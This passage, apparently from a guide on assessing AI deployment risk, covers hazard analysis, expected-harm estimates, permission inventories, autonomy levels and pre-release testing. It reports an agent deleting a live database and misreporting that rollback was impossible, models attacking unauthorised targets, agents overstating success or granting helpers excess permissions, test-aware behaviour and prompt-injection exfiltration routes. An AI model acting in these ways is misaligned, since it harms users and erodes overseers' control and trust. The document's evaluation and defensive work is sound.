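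An operator might set ten times the right dose because the adviser misplaced a decimal point. The adviser might also have calculated correctly from a faulty sensor reading, or its screen might show different units from the pump's. Or the operator might have approved three thousand good recommendations and stopped reading them. A test of the model would reveal only the misplaced decimal point. Rismani and colleagues add that an update, retraining or wider use can outpace the safeguards. Traditional STPA doesn't usually consider this type of cause, because engineers designed it for systems with fixed abilities.

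They also warn that a system meant to advise can end up controlling decisions. The sepsis warning system was meant to support doctors' decisions, but where a hospital required doctors to use it, it constrained those decisions and effectively became a controller. If the utility required its operators to justify in writing every departure from the adviser's figure, its adviser would also move up the diagram, even though its permissions had not changed.

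*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change events and send email. In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but its email to the user's colleagues reveals the appointment, even though every tool has worked properly. To anticipate such leaks, Doshi and colleagues list everyone affected, including people who never chose to use the agent, and identify what each of them values and could lose. They then derive rules that separate software can enforce regardless of what the model decides, such as a ban on emailing private details of an event to people who are not attending it. When they tested a formal model of the agent, an automated checker quickly found leaks, but it found none after they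 added the rules. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a running agent.

Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and more, though this claim deserves some caution because they developed the method. STPA's results also depend on who does the analysis. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used it on an imagined coding agent inside an AI company. They accept that other analysts could draw a different diagram from the same documents and find different hazards. It therefore makes sense for two people to do the analysis separately and compare the hazards they find. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using such methods alongside tests of the model, since each finds problems that the other misses.

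### Estimating the expected harm

STPA is a worst-case method. It produces a list of things to prevent, including those for which a safeguard already exists, but doesn't indicate how often they will happen. For failures that recur often enough to count, a simple formula gives an average:

expected harm per day = uses per day × chance of failure per use × share of failures not caught × harm per uncaught failure

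Suppose that people now use the invented chatbot 500 million times a day, and that it and the control-room adviser each fail once in 100,000 uses.

| | Consumer chatbot | Control-room adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 500 million | 200 |
| Chance of failure per use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures | 5,000 a day | 1 in 500 days |
| Share not caught | 100% | 10% |
| Harm per uncaught failure | $10 | $50 million |
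| Expected harm per day | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm per use | $0.0001 | $50 |

The daily averages differ by a factor of five, which is not much given how rough the inputs are. If the operators caught only half the adviser's failures instead of 90%, the two averages would be equal. Someone who looked only at the averages might treat the deployments as similar problems, with the chatbot slightly more urgent.

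The timing of the losses differs, though. The chatbot's failures cost close to $50,000 every day, or about $18 million a year. Its developer can see them in complaints, pay refunds, release a fix and find out within days whether it worked. The adviser has an uncaught failure only about once in fourteen years, but each one costs $50 million, which could bankrupt a small utility. At that rate, the utility has a 93% chance of getting through any given year without one, so a first year with no failures is weak evidence that the adviser is safe.

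The harm per use shows where to spend money. An extra check that costs $1 per use and catches half of the failures that now get through would cost the utility $200 a day and prevent $5,000 of expected harm. For the chatbot, the same check would cost $500 million a day and prevent $25,000. The chatbot's developer should therefore work on the model's error rate, because one improvement reaches every user at almost no cost per use. The utility should buy checks and physical limits, and may reasonably decide not to use the adviser for chlorine at all.

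### Where the formula breaks down

Multiplying the terms is correct only if they all describe the same failures. The share not caught must be the share of the adviser's actual failures that operators miss, which their general record of spotting mistakes may not predict well. Suppose that a fifth of the adviser's failures come from a faulty sensor whose reading the operators also see. They catch none of those and 90% of the rest, so the share not caught is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 28%, and the expected harm rises from $10,000 to $28,000 a day. Failures may also be more common in the conditions that make them most harmful, such as a flood, and multiplying the average failure rate by the average harm then gives too low a figure.

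Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to clear smoke from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system. Several layers of protection reduce risk much less when one fault can disable them together.

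The formula also treats all harm as if money could make up for it. The chatbot's developer can refund $10 to each of 5,000 people, but no payment can reverse a death. Valuing a poisoning at $50 million may help to compare two safety measures, but it doesn't settle whether the utility may impose that risk on the town. It also helps to run the formula separately for each kind of failure, because a single average for "harm per failure" would hide the differences between them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which concerns a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, notes that sending people to a doctor needlessly mainly adds to the use of health services, whereas telling them to wait can deprive them of life-saving treatment. The feature's errors may also reach patients without a clinician checking them, so the share not caught could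 be close to 100%.

Sometimes nobody knows the rates. If the adviser's true failure rate could be anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, its expected harm is between $1,000 and $100,000 a day, and it is more honest to report that range than a single number. For some harms, there is too little evidence to give even a range. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the probability that a company loses control of its AI systems but decided against it, because there have been no catastrophic cases to count, there is no established way to break the event into steps, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still too immature. Leveson and Thomas go further and argue that software and people don't fail at random in the way that such probabilities require. That seems too strict for unit conversions, which a chatbot does often enough for its errors to be counted. But it is a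 fair warning about sabotage or a novel accident, where it is better to go back to the STPA list and block the worst routes without waiting for a number.

### Testing in conditions of use

A benchmark is the easiest place to get a failure rate, but that rate can be badly wrong. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Each person had to name the possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

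| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. People then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. Of two people who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

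A developer who used the models' own scores to estimate the rate of failure to name a relevant condition would put about 5% into the formula. With real users, the rate was above 65%, roughly thirteen times as high. Neither standard exam questions nor conversations in which another language model played the patient predicted the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results in each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

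The control group did no better than the model users at choosing a course of action, though its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. So people make many of these mistakes without AI. The formula counts all the harm from failures, so to estimate how much the deployment adds, an assessor has to compare that harm with what would happen without the deployment.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, using models that are now old, and their participants were not ill. They expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but think it unclear whether users will benefit. Newer models still make serious mistakes on their own. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems, but that all three sometimes underestimated the urgency.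 Different users can also get very different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 medical students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students probably know better which details matter and which suggestions to discard.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers an explanation for the poor predictions. Benchmarks start from a case already written up, but much of a doctor's skill lies in drawing the history out of the patient. The paper cites a classic study in which doctors who had only the referral letter and the patient's history made a diagnosis that matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

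Tests should also use the deployment's own instructions. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) had 11 models give patients free-form advice and used GPT-5.5 to sort each answer into one of four next steps for the patient. Brief instructions improved the scores of ten of the 11 models, and the range rose from 31.2–50.4 to 46.9–63.4 out of 100. A model's overall score can also fail to show whether it does what a safeguard relies on. *PSEBench* (2026), which tests models on sorting reports of patient safety events, found that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were both highly accurate, but GPT-5 almost never escalated ambiguous cases. A hospital that relied on those cases reaching a person would leave a much larger share of failures uncaught with GPT-5 than with GPT-5.5.

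The water utility can start by running the adviser on live sensor data while operators set doses as usual, then comparing its recommendations with their doses. To measure the share of wrong recommendations that operators miss, it can plant some in simulator drills. If operators catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so the expected harm could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $22,000 a day. The planted errors have to resemble the ones on the STPA list, including those from a faulty sensor. It also helps if operators don't know which shift the drill will fall on, since people who expect a test tend to read the figures more carefully than usual.

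## Assessing what a deployed model is permitted to do

The deployment profile has a single row for permissions. That is enough for the control-room adviser but not for the software company's coding agent, which can change live systems and holds the passwords it needs. An agent like that needs a separate inventory that lists each permission and records whether anyone can undo its effects, how far they can spread and who has to approve its use.

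### The permission inventory

These invented entries describe the coding agent after the company has given it write access to its live systems.

| Permission | What the agent has | Can anyone undo the effects? | How far can they spread? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Code, logs, bug reports, customer records | No, once a record has leaked | Everyone in the records | The owner of each data source, once |
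| Writing | Live code, settings and database | Code, within minutes; deleted data, only from a backup | Every customer | Nobody for routine changes; an engineer for deletions |
| Credentials | A key to the live systems | The company can cancel the key, but not what the agent did with it | Every system the key opens | Security lead |
| Spending | Rents servers, up to $200 a day | Rarely | The company's budget | Nobody below the cap; a manager above it |
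| Network access | Any website | No, once data has gone out | Anyone on the internet | Security lead |
| Memory | Notes it keeps between tasks | Yes, if somebody finds the bad note | Every later task | Nobody |
| Running unattended | Nights and weekends | Depends on the action; delay makes it harder | Grows until somebody looks | Team lead |
| Delegating | Can start helper agents | The company can stop a helper, but not reverse its finished work | Every permission the agent passes on | Nobody |

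A leak of customer records is harder to reverse than most bad edits to code, even though read access looks like the safest permission and people tend to grant it freely. Being able to undo an action also helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. A misplaced decimal point in a memory limit takes seconds to correct, but the service may already be down by then.

Delegation is easy to overlook because its effects depend on which permissions the agent passes on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives an example from a simulation based on OpenAI staff's coding tasks. A user asked for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing code checks and merge the results. Astra allowed the helper to take every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. The job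 needed much less than this. An inventory of only Astra's own permissions would not have included the helper.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, but the agent deleted his live database. SFist (2025) reported that it had also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025).

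The freeze and the rule about showing changes were instructions about what the agent was allowed to do, and it was still technically able to disobey them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and his main remedy was to automatically separate the development database from the live one. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that this would prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit also improved its rollback tools and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

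It therefore makes sense to add a column to the inventory for what enforces each limit. A profile might list "no access" both when an agent has been told not to open a database and when its key doesn't open that database, although these are very different limits. Lemkin's recovery also suggests that the column on undoing effects should be filled in by a person who has recently restored a backup, since the agent's own answer on that point was wrong.

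### Permissions that are dangerous together

Some permissions are fairly safe alone but dangerous in combination. The best-known case is an agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. It is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user.

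The coding agent has all three permissions. It can read customer records, read bug reports that anyone can submit, and reach any website. Someone could submit a bug report instructing it to look up certain customers and send their details to an outside address. Without access to the records, the agent would have nothing to leak. If it read only text written by staff, a stranger would have no easy way to give it the instruction. If it had no way to send data out, the details would stay inside the company. In the invented inventory, the owner of the customer database and the security lead each made a reasonable decision to approve a different one of these permissions, but nobody approved the combination.

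An assessor should count web browsing as a way to send data as well as read it, though it is a less obvious way to send data than email. OpenAI points out that merely loading a web address can leak data, because the address can contain private information that whoever runs the site then receives. The user may see nothing, since the agent can load a link or an image in the background.

These attacks have worked on real products. OpenAI describes one that outside researchers reported in 2025, which succeeded in half of the test runs against an assistant going through a user's emails. Models have become much more resistant since then. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attacks, up from 96.23%. If each attack were independent, an agent facing 100 of them would still have about a 19% chance of obeying at least one, down from about 98%. The attacks in such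 tests come from a system built to find weaknesses, so an ordinary inbox should be much less dangerous. The security firm Gray Swan gave attackers up to 15 attempts at each scenario and estimated that they would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Removing one of the three permissions is more dependable than training the model to ignore the attack. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for organisations in several versions of ChatGPT, removes the model's ability to send data out. SecurityBrief UK reports that in this mode the model browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Turning the mode on also disables several features.

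Eight permissions make 28 pairs and 56 sets of three. Most of these combinations don't matter, but a few are worth checking. An agent that takes in outside text and has a memory can store a bad instruction and act on it weeks later, when nobody connects the action with its source. An agent that can spend money and run unattended is also risky, because a daily cap of $200 still allows $600 between Friday evening and Monday morning.

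### Levels of autonomy

An inventory describes what an agent can do, but not how much it does without asking. Several scales measure this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
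| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action approved |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs, and can only switch the agent off |

Before it had write access, the coding agent was at Level 4. It planned, wrote and tested its changes in a copy of the company's systems, and an engineer approved each release. With write access, it makes routine changes to the live systems while engineers read the logs, which is close to Level 5. It still needs an engineer's approval to delete anything, so it remains at Level 4 for deletions. The company would do better to record a level for each permission, because a single level for the whole agent would hide this difference.

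Suppose the company had instead required an engineer to approve every command on the live systems. The agent would have stayed at Level 4 throughout, but one careless approval could now take the service down, which was impossible before. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An assessor needs to record both, because either can rise while the other stays the same.

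The paper also proposes that an outside body issue autonomy certificates, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. Adding a tool that can change a database would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it, so the coding agent's write access would require a new assessment even though the model had not changed. The proposed test is less convincing. An agent counts as Level 5 if it reaches a set success rate without any help, and as a lower level if it needs help. This measures what the agent can manage alone, which fits poorly with the paper's argument that autonomy is a choice made by an agent's designers.

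*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the scale and requires stricter controls at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) uses a different scale, with five levels numbered from 0 to 4 and based on four kinds of authority. The same level name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one in which "consultant" is the AI's role at Level 2, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is the user's role at Level 3. A contract that limits an agent to "consultant level" should therefore name the scale.

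### How much autonomy people grant in practice

The level in the profile may not last, because users change it over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

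These users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, so Anthropic doesn't think they have stopped paying attention. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that writes code, which people can test before releasing it. It is riskier when the agent changes live systems, because an interruption may come too late.

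The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn went from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that much of it came from users and the product. The software company's 40 engineers could therefore move the agent up a level over a few months without anyone deciding that they should. A change to the approval setting would be a good trigger for a fresh assessment.

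Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its public interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. These figures are reassuring on average, but Claude often overestimated human involvement, and Anthropic could not see what customers' own systems did with the output. Human involvement was also less common on harder work, at 67% of calls on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest.

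### Dots, an existing model with new permissions

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, a set of always-on agents in ChatGPT. They run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, so the launch is an unusually clear case of one model moving into a new deployment. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, work directly on their owner's laptop. They continue long projects without being prompted and look for useful work when nobody has given them any.

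OpenAI's limits on the new permissions fit the inventory well. When a dot does research that nobody asked for, its tools are read-only, and it can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser. In Feng and colleagues' terms, this pairs high autonomy with low agency. It also blocks the obvious ways for private data to leak while no user is watching. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) adds that a dot needs its owner's approval for purchases and leaves password changes to the owner. In a check called auto-review, a second model reviews actions that could affect accounts or share information. A monitoring system can also pause or stop a dot.

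On launch day, OpenAI added an appendix on dots to Astra's system card. Most of the appendix's new tests concern the risks of working for a long time without supervision.

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 50,000 emails, 16,600 of them attacks, over 100 runs | No attack succeeded |
| Permissions or scope that change partway through a task | Dots adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 explicit changes of permission |
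| Chains of tasks in which the limits shift | No severe breaches; moderate overreach in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and 19.7% with ten |
| Misleading hints about what to do unprompted | No misaligned actions in 151 tasks |
| Difficult workplace tasks | Severe misalignment in 0.84%, slightly lower than in Codex, OpenAI's coding product |
| Blocking of high-risk cyber activity | 87.5%, against 85% in Codex |

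OpenAI also reran several of Astra's earlier alignment tests with simulated time limits of up to a year and found no sign that more time made the model more likely to ignore restrictions. Human testers tried to hijack dots or extract private data. Their early findings led OpenAI to tighten its confirmation policy, the instructions on when a dot should stop and ask. OpenAI acknowledges some weaknesses remain but considers them hard to exploit.

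The result on chained tasks is the most informative, because it covers behavior that a short test can't show. OpenAI observed moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with 12. If every task carried the same risk, the rate for the longer runs would be about 14%. The appendix doesn't give the number of runs, so the gap may be due to chance, but it is still a reason for caution about an agent meant to run indefinitely. In the email test, there were no failures in 100 runs of 500 emails each, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per run.

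OpenAI did not repeat its tests of dangerous capabilities. The appendix instead cites Astra's existing results, which rate it High for biological and chemical weapons and Critical for cybersecurity. The argument from full elicitation partly supports this, since the model already had good tools in those tests. A new test could not have raised the cybersecurity rating, because Critical is the top level, but it could in principle have raised the biology rating. Dots can work for far longer than a normal session and hand tasks to other agents, so it would have been useful to know whether the extra time and help made a difference.

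The appendix also contains no estimate of how many people would use dots, or of what would happen if many dots made the same mistake. Still, OpenAI reassessed a good deal. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards, and the company's leaders judged them sufficient before the launch. OpenAI's clause on changed deployment conditions may not have strictly required this reassessment, but the appendix shows other developers a good way to reassess permissions when the weights stay the same.

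### Staying within an authorised target

Anyone deciding what to permit an agent to do will want to know whether it stays within its limits when a task gets difficult. OpenAI built a test of this after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. It then planted a second flag that was much easier to reach, in equipment around the exercise that the model had no authority to attack. No explicit rule blocked the way to this flag, because the test was meant to show whether the model would recognise the limit for itself.

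OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The system card puts Sol's rate at 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases and failed without cheating in the rest.

These figures come from models running without production safeguards, on problems chosen because they were extremely hard or impossible, so Sol's rate is weak evidence of how often it overstepped in ordinary use. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks but did not train Astra on this kind of exercise, so the improvement seems to have carried over to a new situation. But the test involved only two planted services, and Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on this test does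 not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

Another test, by the UK's AI Security Institute, supports that warning. The institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they more explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how far this affected its behaviour. Still, the size of the drop is a strong reason to state an agent's limits explicitly, even when they seem obvious.

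### Whether better-aligned models still need limits

If models increasingly respect limits that nobody has spelled out, restricting their permissions may start to seem like a waste of effort. Evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's tests of its models on workplace tasks designed to tempt them into mistakes, such as making unauthorised payments or deleting data. Adding the confirmation policy cut the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, the older model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, the newer one.

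The confirmation policy is an instruction, which works differently from a technical limit. A technical limit also protects against failures unrelated to alignment. A well-meaning agent can misplace a decimal point, follow a forged email or act on a faulty log, and an attacker can also obtain its key to the live systems. Even allowing for how difficult OpenAI made the tasks, a 3% rate is still a lot of misaligned outcomes for an agent that works all day.

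Permissions granted to one model also tend to stay in place when a newer one replaces it. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised actions. A newer model is therefore not always better at staying within its limits. A company that removed its restrictions because GPT-6 Astra had tested well would probably leave them off for the next model. It would also rely more on monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

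Better alignment does justify asking people for approval less often. Anthropic argues against rules that require a human to approve every action, because they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve whatever appears. For actions that are easy to reverse, a reliable model and a good log may well be enough. The software company could reasonably let its agent release routine changes without asking and still keep the backups behind a key that the agent doesn't have, since that limit would hardly affect the company's ordinary work.

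## Assessing the effects of scale

Limits on permissions restrict what one copy of a model can do, but not how many people use it. The deployment profile records the number of users as "reach", and greater reach changes the risk in three ways. Failures too rare to appear in testing happen daily. People who share a model can all get the same wrong answer at the same time. And once enough people rely on a model, the skills and staff needed to manage without it may disappear.

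The formula for expected harm handles rare failures fairly well because it multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses. It doesn't distinguish failures spread over a year from failures that all happen on one morning, because the average is the same. Its estimates also go out of date as people rely more on the system, because they catch fewer mistakes and each mistake harms them more.

### The rule of three

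Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot runs 100,000 test conversations and finds no failures. The failure rate might be zero, or it might be too low to show up in 100,000 conversations. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean result. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

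For 100,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 100,000. At 500 million uses a day, that allows up to 15,000 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chatbot, 500 million uses a day | Control-room adviser, 200 uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1.5 million failures a day | 3 failures every 5 days |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 15,000 a day | 1 every 5 or 6 months |
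| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 150 a day | 1 every 46 years |

The chatbot's developer would need to run 1.5 billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day. Users have that many conversations in three days, so they will probably encounter the rarest failures before any tester does.

The bound depends on how the tests were made and graded. If the developer made the 100,000 conversations by rewording 100 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests would, and the bound could be close to 3%. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles. If real users ask harder questions than the testers did, the rule doesn't apply to them.

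### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show how likely each request is to succeed. A model that refuses a dangerous request might still answer it once in 10,000 attempts, and some requests come much closer to succeeding than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures that have not yet happened. It estimates an elicitation probability for each test query, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and then examines how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

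Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the riskiest 1% each have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the single riskiest has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. A developer planning for 100,000 queries should therefore expect one that succeeds about once in 60 attempts, far more often than the riskiest test query.

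Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top end.

They tested this on older Claude models, using requests for help with making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of sample sizes, they did so in 72% of cases. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest. They also found that the total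 risk can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed, because many small chances add up.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three gives only an upper limit, and a developer can use this method to anticipate a failure nobody has seen. Its main weakness is the assumption that future queries will resemble the test queries. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and Jones and colleagues did not study such changes. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Forecasting a day's use of the invented chatbot from 1,000 tests would mean extrapolating 500,000-fold.

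### Simulating a deployment before release

The most direct way to make test queries resemble real ones is to reuse real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a real conversation with an older model, with identifying details removed, deletes the older model's last reply and has the new model write its own. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to see how well the test predicted the new model's behaviour.

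OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, did so in 7. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for something that happens 10 times in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

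Some forecasts were much worse. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked for that model, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially. Those cases matter most for a release decision, but a developer can't know beforehand which they will be.

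Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict users. Rare behaviour is a harder problem, because OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At the invented chatbot's scale, failures too rare to measure could still happen up to 2,500 times a day.

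Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and call other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast, so OpenAI gives another model a copy of the code and has it simulate the tools. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, complete the final step of each.

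| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2, such as overstating success | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Severity 3, such as deleting cloud data without asking | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| Severity 4, part of a broader misaligned plan | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning showed awareness of a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra's rate of severity 3 flags was 53% lower than Sol's, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The gap could partly reflect models behaving well when they suspect a test, but it was 57% when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model voiced that suspicion. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. There were no severity 4 flags, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be up to one in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor catches every case. OpenAI treats the results as evidence only about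 use by its own staff, because outside customers use the model differently.

The best check on such forecasts for coding comes from the previous release. OpenAI's simulation had indicated that Sol would take severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored real internal use. This was an easier test than a true forecast, since some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using a near-final version of Sol. OpenAI could not fairly check its ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. The method has predicted the direction of large changes well, but developers shouldn't yet rely on it for exact rates.

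### Shared models and shared mistakes

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't show whether many failures will happen at the same time. At one failure in 100,000 uses, the hypothetical chatbot fails about 1.8 million times a year. Suppose an update makes it misstate the dose of a common children's painkiller, and 20,000 parents ask about that medicine before anyone notices. The year's total rises by only about 1%, but pharmacists and emergency departments have to deal with all 20,000 cases at once. A parent who checks with a friend may also get the same wrong dose if the friend asked the chatbot.

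Researchers call the use of one model by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the argument against it in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because all its users make the same mistakes. In hiring, for example, a good candidate whom one firm wrongly rejects can usually apply to another, but if every firm uses the same model, they all reject that candidate. No firm has much reason to give up the more accurate tool on its own, so the problem doesn't correct itself.

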